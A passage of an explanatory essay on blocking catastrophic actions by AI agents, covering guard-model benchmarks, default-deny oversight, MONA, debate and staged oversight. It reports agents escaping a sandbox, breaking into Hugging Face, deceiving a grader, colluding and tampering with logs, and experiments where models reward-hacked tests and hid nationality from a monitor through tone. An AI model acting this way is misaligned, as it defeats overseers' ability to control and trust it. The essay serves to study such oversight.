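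This is the strongest support for premise 3, because the overseer can't catch up by hiring more people. But it requires an agent that hides something, or training that rewards hiding, and premise 4 covers whether either occurs. An overseer can sometimes destroy a message without finding it, for instance by redrawing the cat picture before anyone receives it. That option is less attractive when the action is a program that has to run exactly as written.

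A comment on Arbital's copy of *Informed oversight* points out that in the Sudoku case, the agent can justify its answer and is easily given a reason to do so. In the hidden-message case, there is no short proof that an action is good, only a proof that it is bad. The commenter expects realistic cases to have many arguments on both sides, and asks how an overseer can get the agent to reveal the arguments against its action.

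The central difficulty for a default-allow blocker is that it stops an action only when someone gives it grounds for alarm, and the only party with those grounds may be the agent that wants the action to go through. The overseer can't learn anything from the agent's silence, because an honest agent would also have nothing to report. Rewarding the agent for useful information creates another problem, which the commenter also raises. Because the agent chooses the action too, it will favor actions that give it a lot to report.

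Saunders, in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, tries to deter concealment. He assumes that the overseer can describe a set of pieces of advice, at least one of which would expose any concealment. Suppose the set has a million members, only one of them works, and the overseer tries one at random. The overseer would then catch the agent one time in a million, so to deter cheating, the penalty would have to be roughly a million times what the agent gains by it. Saunders lists estimating the detection probability and describing a general set of advice as unsolved problems.

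Even if both problems were solved, the scheme would be of little use to a blocker, which would still let the forbidden action through in 999,999 of a million cases. The scheme relies on the agent understanding the penalty and responding to it. In the Atari games, penalties without blocking reduced catastrophes but never eliminated them.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

These examples bear on an older dispute about oversight. Jan Leike, who has led alignment research at OpenAI and Anthropic, argues that evaluating work is generally easier than producing it. If so, people could oversee systems that do the work better than they can. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, denies that evaluation is generally easier.

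Checking a result can be much easier than producing it, or much harder. Finding the two prime factors of a 600-digit number can be beyond any existing computer, but multiplying them to check the answer takes an instant. Similarly, a mathematical proof written for a computer to verify can be hard to find but easy to check. In contrast, anyone can write a program that stops, but no procedure can determine for every program whether it will stop. Some qualities of the same product are also harder to judge than others. A shopper can compare the cameras of two phones in a few minutes and still have no idea which battery will fail in its third year.

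In the favorable examples, the overseer checks whether something is present, such as a factorization or a valid proof, and the answer itself supplies the evidence. The unfavorable examples tend to require checking that something is absent, such as a hidden message, a defect or a forgotten step. A blocker has to make this second kind of check, because an action is safe only if none of its consequences is catastrophic.

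In some cases, it is still easy to check that an action won't cause a bad outcome. In Pong, for example, the overseer had one bad outcome to look for. Checking gets harder as the agent can affect more things, so restricting what the agent can reach makes checking easier without requiring a smarter overseer.

Blockers also don't need checking to be easier than producing, so the dispute does not fully apply to them. A hospital could reasonably spend ten times as long checking a dosing program as the agent spent writing it. Checking does have to remain feasible as agents improve, which it might for a large but readable piece of software but does not for the 60-bit string.

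### How well models judge agents' actions

The overseer of a software agent is increasingly another AI model, usually called a guardrail or guard model. In tests, these models are poor at recognizing dangerous actions, even ones that people can judge.

Zheng and colleagues collected 4,939 actions from 193 websites. Trained annotators explored each site for up to an hour and sorted the actions they found into three classes. An action was safe if its effects were trivial, like following a link, and low-risk if they were minor and reversible, like adding an item to a cart. High-risk actions, such as deleting an account or sending an email, had serious or irreversible effects. Three other annotators reviewed the labels. A model then had to predict the class from the page and the proposed action.

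The models tested, which came out in 2025 or earlier, did badly without special training. OpenAI's o3 recognized between 26% and 51% of the high-risk actions, depending on the set of websites and on whether it saw a screenshot or text. GPT-4o-mini recognized 80% in one test but misjudged most of the low-risk actions in that test. Training a small open model on the data helped far more than using a bigger one. The small model's recall on high-risk actions rose from about 20% to 90% on new websites of familiar kinds, but only to 67% on kinds it had never seen. Zheng and colleagues point out that even 95% recall would let one risky action in 20 through.

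Some of the errors were false alarms about steps that only resemble the dangerous one. Models rated a "Checkout" button as high-risk, although clicking it didn't place the order. They also rated intermediate pages of a passport application as high-risk, although the application isn't submitted until the final "Submit". An overseer can't tell from a button's wording whether clicking it is the final step. The annotators could carry out an action when that was the only way to label it, but a blocker has to decide beforehand.

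*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) removed that advantage. Its annotators labeled 324 desktop computer actions using exactly what the guard model would see: the user's instruction, the current screen and its text description, and the proposed action. The labels were "allowed", "unrelated" (off-task but harmless) and "unsafe". The best model tested, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, was right 79.9% of the time. Its reported scores imply that it caught about 70% of the unsafe actions.

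Gemini did worse than its average on the most realistic cases. These were 58 actions for which the researchers had changed the computer's contents so that doing an ordinary task carelessly would cause damage. For instance, a user asks the agent to clear their YouTube history, and the browser also holds other history that the agent should leave alone. Gemini was right on half of these actions. A guardrail that approved everything would have been right on 53%, since 31 of the 58 were in fact allowed.

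Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan also tested the guardrail on 45 complete tasks of this sort. Without it, the agent (Claude Sonnet 4.5) completed 28 safely and caused damage in 17. With it, the agent completed 28 safely and caused damage in 15, and the guardrail halted the other two. The guardrail made one unsafe run safe and halted another, but it also halted a run that would have been safe. The exact figures mean little with so few runs, but a guardrail that is right about 80% of single actions evidently can leave most of the damage in place.

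The study of omissions used newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Feng and colleagues first looked at coding runs in which the agent's software worked as requested. When GLM-5.3 was the agent, GPT-5.6 Sol labeled 57% of these runs as omitting a safety step and 30% as containing a forbidden action. The researchers then assembled 240 runs, half with at least one omission, and two experienced software engineers corrected the labels. A guard model had to read each run and list the missing steps.

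Of the 14 existing models, Opus 4.8 found the most missing steps, at 49%. The best score for listing a run's omissions completely and without errors was 10%. Models built as guards did worse than most general ones, and one of them never reported an omission. Feng and colleagues averaged the results of five models and found that recall fell from 43% when at most four actions followed the earliest omission to 25% when more than 16 did, which is a bad sign for agents that work for days.

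A blocker on the "finish" action has an easier job than these scores suggest, because it can stop a run without identifying which step was omitted. Opus 4.8 flagged an omission in 112 of the 120 runs that had one and in 25 of the 120 that didn't. That false alarm rate might be tolerable where the stakes are high. But the agent still has to repair the omission, which requires identifying the missing step. Feng and colleagues trained a guard model for this purpose and tested it on 186 coding tasks, where the share the agent completed securely rose from 6.5% to 15.1%.

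People supplied the correct answers for all three benchmarks, so none of them can contain a catastrophe that people cannot recognize. Feng and colleagues discarded the runs on which their two engineers could not settle the answer. This is sound practice for a benchmark, but it removes the cases closest to premise 3. The scores therefore show that guard models miss many actions that humans can recognize as dangerous, but they are not evidence for or against the claim that humans would also fail to recognize some dangerous actions.

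### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They were apparently looking for the answers to their test. No overseer stopped these capable agents from causing serious harm, so the incident could look like a case of premise 3.

The timing suggests that overseers missed the agents' actions rather than misjudged them. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents compromised Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on July 19 and connected it to the break-in the next day, after Hugging Face had announced that it had been attacked. Nobody at OpenAI was reviewing the agents' actions before they ran, and the company had switched off some of its usual safeguards so that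 the test would show the models' full ability.

One of the missing safeguards works much like a catastrophe blocker. In OpenAI's coding product, a reviewer model can check commands that need special permissions before they run, and block them or ask the user. OpenAI later ran this reviewer on records of the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record it tested. The agents also wrote openly in their reasoning about what they were doing, including their attempts to deceive the automated grader. So most of these actions were recognizable, at least to a model that reviewed them.

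That result deserves some caution because it comes from a preliminary test by OpenAI of its own product, and the report gives no rate of false alarms. Stopping most dangerous attempts may also not be enough against persistent agents. If a reviewer stops 90% of dangerous attempts and an agent makes 20 independent ones, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. These agents were persistent, since 93% of the tasks they discussed among themselves came from the 22% of the test that no model has ever solved.

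The number of agents also made oversight harder. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes an outside review by two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, which counted about 1,200 agents in separate environments between July 7 and July 13. The agents worked together for days to trick the test's scoring system. They also tried to tamper with logs, which can hide actions from an overseer rather than make them harder to understand. A reviewer that reads one agent's commands at a time could judge each command correctly and still miss a plan shared among hundreds of agents. The investigators had to limit their review to the week that OpenAI had defined as the incident, so it provides little information about the weeks before.

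A case from those earlier weeks better fits the argument against blocking. On June 27, a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity inside its research systems. Responders traced the activity to agents taking the same hacking test, and the on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents continued until July 4, when they overloaded an internal service and it went down. The next day, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI made repairs and resumed the tests on July 7, and agents reached the public internet again on July 8. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports several such signals that the company missed or failed to act on.

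On June 27, staff looked at the activity with the time and tools they had and judged it acceptable. By the definition used here, that comes close to an unrecognizable catastrophe. But people were able to understand the activity, since responders worked out how serious it was within hours of investigating the outage. One plausible reason for the mistake is that hacking was the agents' assignment, so signs of hacking looked normal. The staff may have lacked context more than intelligence, which is much easier to fix than the problem in premise 3.

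The evidence from 2026 therefore shows overseers failing well before agents become incomprehensible. It doesn't show that incomprehensible actions are impossible or far off, and a harm that nobody could understand might not appear in an incident report. OpenAI responded partly by increasing its monitoring, using systems that read the agents' reasoning and are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of surfacing a problem. It also now expects staff to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

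## Blocking every action that has not been shown to be safe

Premise 5 doesn't apply to a default-deny blocker, because it blocks any action that nobody can evaluate. Its overseer has to recognize enough safe actions for the agent to do its work, but doesn't have to recognize catastrophes.

### Two conditions for success

Take all the actions open to an agent in some state. Let C be the catastrophic ones, J the ones the overseer judges safe, and U the ones useful enough to justify running the agent. A default-deny blocker runs only the actions in J. It works if two conditions hold:

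- J ∩ C = ∅ (the safety condition): nothing the overseer judges safe is catastrophic.
- J ∩ U ≠ ∅ (the usefulness condition): the overseer judges at least one useful action safe.

Suppose that a hospital's appointment system has become slow and the agent can do one of four things:

| Action | Fixes the problem | Catastrophic | Overseer's judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | No | No | Safe |
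| Restart the server overnight | Yes | No | Safe |
| Install new database engine A | Yes | No | Can't tell |
| Install new database engine B | Yes | Yes, it slowly corrupts patient records | Can't tell |

Both conditions hold. J contains doing nothing and restarting the server. Neither is catastrophic, and restarting is useful. The blocker stops engine B even though nobody has recognized the danger, while a default-allow blocker would have let it run.

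Now suppose that the fault is in the old database engine, so a restart doesn't help. Only the two new engines are useful, and neither is in J. The blocker is as safe as before, but the agent can't fix the fault. Engine A is in fact harmless, but if the overseer can't tell the two engines apart, any grounds for approving A are also grounds for approving B, and approving both breaks the safety condition.

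More generally, an overseer who cannot distinguish two actions has to judge both safe or neither. To meet the safety condition, J must leave out every harmless action that has a catastrophic look-alike. The usefulness condition then fails on any task where every useful action has such a look-alike.

### What it means to understand an action

Seeing nothing wrong with an action isn't enough to approve it, so the reply depends on what counts as grounds for approval. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, debated this with Christiano in an online exchange about the informed oversight problem. They were discussing the scores an agent receives in training, but a blocker's verdicts raise the same issues.

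Dai asked why the overseer couldn't give a low rating to any action whose rationale they couldn't see. This would limit the agent to the overseer's level, but developers could strengthen the overseer later. The agent could also submit an explanation with each action.

Christiano replied that some actions work well for reasons that are very hard to discover, and that such actions are plausibly an important part of how people behave intelligently. An overseer who insists on knowing why an action works will never permit them. Strengthening the overseer may not help, because by the time the overseer understands one such action, the agent may have found better ones that are even harder to understand. Explanations are not enough either, because the overseer sometimes needs to hear why an action is bad, and an agent can learn complicated patterns from its training data that no explanation would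 reveal.

Dai then suggested that the overseer could approve an action after seeing that it works. Christiano thought this brought back the original problem, since the agent may know why an action that appeared to work was harmful.

Christiano also doubted that a rule of accepting only understood actions has a clear meaning. Every action has many consequences that people understand and many that they don't, so the rule, taken literally, would leave J empty.

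Dai offered a more modest test, in which overseers ask how much they would approve of the action if they had thought of it themselves. They would still approve some actions that turn out badly, but people who make their own decisions also choose some actions that turn out badly. Christiano thought the two cases differed, because a person who works out a sophisticated plan understands why it should succeed. An agent that searches many plans for one the overseer will approve may find one that gets approved for the wrong reasons. He added that people who ran such a powerful search would face the same danger.

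He conceded that overseers must sometimes trust an action because similar ones have turned out well. This brings back some of the risk even when they judge every action in advance. Dai pointed out that people take this risk without AI agents too. Someone with an unreliable detector of network attacks might try several defenses, find one that merely fools the detector, and keep using it.

Christiano is right that nobody can trace every consequence of an action. But to allow an action, the overseer only needs grounds to believe that none of its consequences will be catastrophic, and there are at least two ways to make this precise.

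One way is to limit what the action can affect. If a program runs on a machine with no network connection and can change only one folder, which has a backup elsewhere, the overseer can approve it without understanding the program. The overseer does have to understand the boundary, which software can often enforce with a list of permitted operations. The boundary also has to hold, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face had escaped from an environment meant to isolate them. Even if it holds, useful results have to leave the machine at some point, and they can cause harm once they do. For example, a drug designed on the machine could hurt the patients who take it.

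The other option is to require the overseer to write down what each part of an action is for before it runs, and to remove any part they can't explain. This would catch a line of code that serves no purpose. But a harmful part may also do something useful, so explaining how a part helps is not evidence that it does no harm.

Having the agent write the justification saves labor. Christiano raised the possibility of training an agent to choose an action and an explanation together, scored by the overseer's rating of the action plus a measure of how informative the explanation is. But Saunders observed in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* that the two parts of this score conflict whenever a good explanation would lower the rating.

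### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealized agent that does not need anyone to evaluate whether an action is safe. The agent judges each plan by the worst result that any plausible hypothesis predicts, a kind of pessimism that some proposed harm predictors share. When even the best plan does badly by this standard, a mentor acts instead, either a human or a policy known to be safe.

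The agent's hypotheses are world-models, each of which predicts what the agent will observe and what reward it will receive after any series of actions. The agent assigns every model a prior probability and updates it by Bayes' rule. At each step, it goes down the list from the most probable model until the total probability exceeds a chosen fraction β. It then picks the policy π whose lowest value across those models is highest:

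π^β = argmax_π min_{ν ∈ M^β} V_ν^π

Here M^β is the set of models on the shortened list, and V_ν^π is the expected discounted reward of policy π if model ν is true, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

Suppose three models have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A bold plan has values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0 under them, while a cautious plan has 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. With β = 0.8, the list includes only the first two models, and the agent picks the bold plan because its worst value is 0.8, compared with 0.5 for the cautious plan. With β = 0.95, the list includes all three, and the agent picks the cautious plan because its worst value is 0.4, compared with 0 for the bold plan.

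A pessimistic agent rarely tries anything new, so it needs the mentor to show it what is possible. At each step, it samples a world-model and a model of the mentor according to their current probabilities, and uses them to calculate how well the mentor would do. If the result exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses whenever every policy has a worst-case value of zero.

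The safety guarantee concerns any event E that has not yet happened, such as a particular disaster. Over the agent's whole lifetime, the probability that it never causes E for the first time by its own choice is at least

1 − (1 − β) / w(μ_E)

where w(μ_E) is the prior probability of one particular model, μ_E. This model matches the true environment until E happens and predicts zero reward forever afterward. Until E happens, its predictions are identical to those of the true model, so experience can never count against it more than against the truth. If β is high enough, μ_E very probably stays on the agent's list for good, and any action that would cause E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then chooses something else or defers to the mentor. If μ_E starts with a probability of one in a million, keeping the risk below 1% requires 1 − β to be no more than one in 100 million.

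Nobody has to describe E or be able to recognize it, so the guarantee covers catastrophes that an overseer would wave through. It needs strong assumptions, however:

- The true environment is among the agent's models.
- The models include everything that a program can compute within some limit on time and memory, and a program can check for E within a related limit.
- The true reward never falls below some positive minimum.

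The guarantee also doesn't cover what the mentor does, so developers have to trust the mentor not to cause the disaster. They need less from the mentor than from a blocker's overseer, who also has to recognize dangerous actions by the agent. Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor watching an agent may fail to recognize a series of actions that leads to disaster, even if the series is too complex for the mentor ever to carry out by accident.

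The guarantee applies to harmless new actions as well as disasters. A model in which all reward stops after the first email to a new supplier is at least as simple as one in which it stops after a disaster, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent wouldn't send that email either. If the mentor sends it and rewards continue, the model is refuted and the agent can send such emails itself, so the range of permitted actions grows as the mentor sets precedents.

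The agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers falls to zero, but Cohen and Hutter give no bound on how long this takes. The agent can also surpass its mentor. In one example, the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads earns twice the reward. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, however high β is. Cohen and Hutter give only informal arguments that it would outperform a human in complex environments. The agent is also computationally intractable unless its set of models is very simple, so they offer it as a guide for designing practical systems.

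### Approving steps in foresight

A more practical method changes how developers train the agent. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, call it myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for rewards that arrive much later, whether or not anyone understands the connection. A MONA agent gets credit only for the immediate reward and for the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later:

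Ordinary training: maximize r(s, a) + the expected sum of later rewards

MONA: maximize r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a)

Here r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the overseer's approval, which must not depend on how the action turns out. The agent can still learn long plans, but only from steps that look worthwhile to the overseer in advance. If a step would pay off in a way the overseer can't foresee, training gives the agent no reason to take it, even if the overseer notices nothing wrong with the plan. MONA also weakens premise 4, because it makes the agent less likely to learn such plans.

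In one experiment, a model based on Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, even if they covered little of the problem, and then for the share of those tests its code passed. Under ordinary training, it learned to write trivial tests and code that passed them without solving the problem. Agents trained with MONA on the same reward signals earned less reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

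The loan experiment is closer to the problem of unrecognizable catastrophes. A model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant based only on the rewritten text. A second model monitored the rewrite and penalized any mention of nationality. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time.

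Under ordinary training, the agent scored higher than is possible without knowing the nationality, yet its monitoring penalties stayed below 0.002 out of 1. It had learned to convey the nationality through the tone of the summary. It praised the very low debt-to-income ratio of a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113 a year, but warned of an extremely low margin for an English teacher with the same figures. Changing only the nationality on the applications greatly reduced the agent's performance. The MONA agents scored about as well as is possible without the nationality, and the same change had no effect on them.

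This difference arose because, under MONA, the reward for a correct decision could not reinforce the way the agent had written the summary. The monitor doesn't explain it, since the results were much the same when the researchers accidentally reversed its penalty and so rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality.

The researchers also used a small grid on which an agent had to push one of two blocks into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a block going in, so an agent that covered the camera with one block could score twice. An agent that optimized one step at a time, with accurate approval, did the task as intended. Agents with longer horizons learned to cover the camera. When the approval was noisy, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, some horizons let it do so without learning to cover the camera.

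Another loan test supports Christiano's warning about approving whatever works. Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed model make the loan decision from each summary and based the approval on the result. The agent resumed conveying nationality through tone, and the fixed model detected it.

MONA prevents only tricks that take more than one step. In the coding task, for example, the agent could still write code that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer. Training still rewards the agent for making a single step look better than it is. Developers also have to keep each step small enough to judge and too small to do unacceptable damage, which could severely restrict very capable agents. The evidence is limited, since both language-model tasks had only two steps and used a model from 2024.

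Farquhar and colleagues rank several rules for approving a step, which give "understood" another precise meaning. The strictest is to approve a step to the extent that it would help the overseer finish the task themselves. A looser rule, which they expect will often be right, is to approve a step if the overseer can see why it would help the agent. They also consider using a prediction market, where traders bet on the result. In the loan task, traders might spot the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would then unknowingly approve the trick.

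### When refusing is itself dangerous

A default-deny blocker also needs a fallback action outside C. Often there is one. For example, an agent can usually leave an email unsent without causing a disaster. But suppose a transmission line fails and the agent running a power grid proposes to cut off one district. The overseer can't confirm within ten seconds that this is safe, so the blocker refuses, and the overload brings down the whole grid. The refusal causes a catastrophe even though the overseer never judged an unsafe action to be safe.

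The overseer could compare the risks instead. If cutting off the district has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and doing nothing has a 20% chance, cutting it off is better, even though nobody has shown that to be safe. But comparing risks abandons the default-deny rule in an emergency, when the overseer has the least time to think. An agent that could influence the estimates, or create the emergency, could use the exception to get an action approved.

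The pessimistic agent handles this case by deferring to the mentor when every option, including doing nothing, has a worst-case value of zero. This works if the mentor can act in time and knows what to do, but a mentor who understands the grid no better than the overseer would be guessing.

A sounder remedy is to keep the agent out of such situations. The overseer would judge an action safe only if it leaves a known safe fallback available, and the fallback would have to meet the same test. The agent could then run the grid only at loads that human staff could manage if it stopped. This rule excludes any job that only the agent can do, and it doesn't help in an emergency whose cause the overseer never considered.

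### The cost in usefulness

Default-deny blocking answers the argument for tasks with enough steps the overseer can check, but the argument still holds for other tasks. The blocker prevents catastrophe as long as it meets the safety condition and has a safe fallback. The agent can still work faster than people and find solutions that are hard to discover but easy to check. It can't use strategies whose safety the overseer can't establish, and those strategies may account for much of a more capable agent's value. The losses also compound over long tasks. If each necessary step independently has a 99% chance of approval and blocked steps have no substitute, the agent has only a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of completing a 100-step task.

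Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the loss with a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, in its match against Lee Sedol. Top players first thought Move 37 of the second game was a blunder, but later recognized it as brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would have had great difficulty learning it, because no overseer would have approved it in advance. An agent that misses such a move in Go loses at most a game, but in medicine it could miss a cure. Developers who accept that loss may also fall behind those who don't, which was Christiano's concern about competitiveness. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because they considered those systems' risks too limited to justify its drawbacks.

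## Using AI systems to help the overseer judge actions

If the overseer judged actions better, a default-deny blocker could approve more useful actions, and a default-allow blocker would miss fewer catastrophes. AI systems could help by reading changes too long for people to read, supplying facts that nobody on the team knows, and simulating what an action would do. With enough of this help, premise 3 might no longer hold.

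### The regress of stronger judges

Christiano's 2016 essay set a high standard for this help by calling for the judge to be a team of humans and AI systems that is more competent than the agent. In the earlier example of a software change that will bring down a power grid next winter, such a team would understand grids better than the agent does, so it could foresee the failure even if the agent did not report it.

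If the team's competence comes from an AI adviser that understands grids better than the agent does, the adviser could also persuade the humans on the team to approve the change. People who can't evaluate the agent's proposal probably can't evaluate the advice either. They would need a more competent team to check the adviser, and that team would need an even more capable AI system, which someone would also have to check.

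There are two common ways to stop this regress. One is to build a competent team out of AI systems that are each weaker than the agent and therefore easier to trust. The other is to start with a system that people can check, use it to check a slightly stronger one, and continue until some trusted system is strong enough to check the agent.

### A weaker model with more time

In 2024, the Alignment Research Center described a default design for a catastrophe detector, in which a weaker, trusted model examines each action that the stronger agent suggests. The weaker model gets four advantages to make up for its lack of ability:

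- It has more time than the agent, so it can examine every part of the action in detail.
- It can question the agent about what each part does and look for inconsistencies in the answers.
- It can run its own experiments to test the agent's claims and look for side effects.
- It can flag any part that it doesn't understand as potentially catastrophic.

In the power grid example, the model could read the change line by line, ask the agent what a certain threshold is for, and run the new software against a simulated January. The simulation seems the most valuable check, because its result doesn't depend on the agent's honesty. But it will reveal the failure only if someone thinks to simulate January and the simulation includes whatever makes the grid fail. Questioning the agent works only if it can't keep a false story consistent. Requiring the model to flag whatever it doesn't understand is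 a form of default-deny, and it reduces the agent's usefulness as much as default-deny does with a human overseer.

The Alignment Research Center gives two conditions under which the design fails. A much smarter agent may find a catastrophic action that the weaker model doesn't recognize. The weaker model may also mistake harmless actions for catastrophic ones, just as image classifiers mislabel pictures altered to fool them. If harmless agents trigger such mistakes more often than deceptive agents slip up in training, the detector can't tell the two kinds of agent apart.

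For the first condition, a small chance that the weaker model recognizes the action is very different from no chance. A small chance is enough for the center's risk estimates, even one in a trillion in its example of a skilled burglar. A blocker needs a higher chance if it checks only once, but it can repeat the check.

Suppose the weaker model flags a catastrophic action in 1% of its runs and a comparable safe action in 0.1%. Over 1,000 independent runs, it flags the catastrophic action about ten times and the safe one about once. A blocker that stops any action with at least five flags would then catch about 97% of such catastrophic actions and stop about 0.4% of the safe ones. More runs don't help if the model never flags the catastrophic action.

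Repeated runs also help little when each one is very unlikely to succeed. An overseer who has to guess the 60-bit secret behind a disguised string has about a 1 in 10¹⁸ chance of succeeding, and 1,000 runs raise that only to about 1 in 10¹⁵. The gain from repetition also depends on the runs being independent, and runs of the same model on the same action may well fail for the same reason each time.

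### Oversight in stages

A very weak system can't check a very strong one, so staged oversight is meant to keep the capability gap at each stage small. But every stage has to work. If each of ten stages independently succeeds 95% of the time, the whole chain succeeds about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). For the whole chain to succeed 95% of the time, each stage would have to succeed about 99.5% of the time.

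Using fewer stages leaves fewer chances to fail, but then each stage has to span a larger gap. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to quantify this trade-off. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" oversees and a "Houdini" tries to defeat the oversight. They then rated the players as chess federations do, with Elo scores. The Guard's chance of winning depends on the two scores:

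P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

Here E_H and E_G are the Houdini's and the Guard's scores in that game. The Guard wins half the time when the scores are equal and one game in eleven when it is 400 points behind. For each game, the researchers fitted lines that relate these scores to a model's general ability. They took their measure of general ability from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes between pairs of answers.

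Stages can help when the Guard has an advantage over a Houdini of the same general ability. Suppose this advantage is 400 points, one point of general ability is worth one point in the game for both players, and the agent is 1,000 points more capable than the most capable trusted system. With a single check, the Guard is 600 points behind and wins 3% of the time. With five stages of 200 points each, the Guard is 200 points ahead at every stage and wins each one 76% of the time, so it wins all five about 25% of the time (0.76⁵). Ten stages lower this to about 19%. Without the 400-point advantage, a single check is the best option, and it succeeds only 0.3% of the time.

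The researchers used the fitted lines to estimate how often oversight succeeds, with the best number of stages, when the final Houdini is 400 points more capable in general than the first Guard:

| Game | The Houdini's aim | The Guard's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Hide among five villagers and eliminate them | Find the impostor and vote it out | 13.5% |
| Debate | Win the argument for an assigned answer | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
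| Backdoor Code | Hide a flaw in a program that still passes its tests | Notice that the program has a flaw | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company | Keep it from escaping | 9.4% |

These rates are low, and they fall further as the gap grows. The rate for debate is low too, because a judge guessing at random would be right 50% of the time.

The estimates are also uncertain. Engels and colleagues played only single-stage games and calculated the multi-stage results from the fitted lines. The most and least capable models in their list were 274 points apart, so they did not directly test a gap of 400. The models date from early 2025 or before and misbehaved because the researchers told them to.

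Of the four games, Backdoor Code is the closest to what a blocker does, and its result is less alarming than it looks in the table. Even the strongest Houdinis won only about half their games against the weakest Guards. Stronger Houdinis won more often because more of their backdoors worked, and the working ones were no harder to spot. But the game didn't penalize false alarms, so a Guard could have won every round by flagging every program.

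The effect of greater capability differs from game to game. In debate, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters did not. In Mafia, the ability to detect deception grew faster than the ability to deceive. In Backdoor Code, the Houdinis improved faster than the Guards. So whether stages help depends on the kind of action an overseer has to check, and it would be risky to assume that dangerous actions resemble the games that favor the overseer.

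### Debate as a veto

An overseer who can't follow a whole plan may still be able to check one claim about it. This is the idea behind debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a weaker judge decides which side is right.

A blocker could use debate to decide whether to veto an agent's action. One debater defends the action, and a challenger looks for a flaw. The blocker stops the action if the challenger can show the judge a single flaw serious enough to make it catastrophic. Debate suits a blocker well because one catastrophic consequence is enough to justify blocking an action, whatever its benefits.

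Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) explain in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* how this could work for a large software change. The challenger claims that a certain function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The defender traces the function step by step to show that the value is right. The challenger then disputes one step, a call to a software library, and the defender cites the library's documentation. The challenger answers that the live system runs a different version of the library. The judge can look up the version number and settle the dispute without reading the rest of the change.

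Narrowing the dispute saves a lot of work. If the defender claims that a million steps are all correct, the challenger can say which half contains an error, then which half of that half, and so on. After 20 rounds they are arguing about a single step.

Debate could also help with the informed oversight problem. In the hidden-message example, only the agent knew the reasons for alarm, and it wanted its action approved. Debate adds a challenger that gains by revealing such reasons, provided it knows them. If the agent secretly picked a 60-bit number and disguised it, a copy of the agent that didn't see the choice would be no better than the overseer at detecting it. The challenger also has to want to win, and Engels and colleagues point out that advanced debaters might instead cooperate to deceive the judge.

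### Obfuscated arguments

Beth Barnes and Christiano raised a more basic objection in 2020. A dishonest debater can break a false claim into many smaller ones, so that both sides know one of them is false but neither can tell which. This strategy came up on its own when people tried debate in practice.

Their example relies on the fact that it can be easy to show that a number has factors but hard to find them. Take a number with hundreds of digits that is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can tell that it isn't prime by running a quick calculation called the Miller–Rabin test. The dishonest debater still claims that it is prime, divides all the smaller numbers into ten ranges, and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. One of these statements must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without finding a factor, which could take longer than anyone can wait.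 If the honest debater guesses a range, the dishonest debater divides that range into ten and repeats the claim.

For a blocker, the equivalent is a plan that the challenger has good reason to think is catastrophic, but can't show where it goes wrong. A blocker that allows plans by default would let this one run because nobody has shown a flaw, while one that denies them by default would stop it, along with sound plans that depend on the same kind of safety argument.

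One remedy is to make the debaters write out the entire argument in enough detail for a person to check. For a software change, they would have to document how every piece of code works, which would remove most of debate's appeal.

### Prover–estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the rules so that the honest side no longer has to find the false claim. One debater, Alice the prover, breaks her main claim into subclaims. The other, Bob the estimator, only has to say how probable each subclaim is, taking into account how they depend on one another. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low, and the process repeats with that subclaim. In the last round, a human judges a claim small enough to check. In each round, Alice earns points in proportion to Bob's error, but only if she named its direction correctly.

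Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, only one of them false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can say that exactly one is false and give each a 90% chance of being true. Since the main claim needs all ten to be true, this amounts to calling it false. The uncertainty now hurts Alice, the dishonest debater, because she would gain a lot by picking the false subclaim but can only guess which it is. Nine times in ten she picks a true one, and Bob's 90% estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she obfuscates again in the next round, his error falls to about one point.

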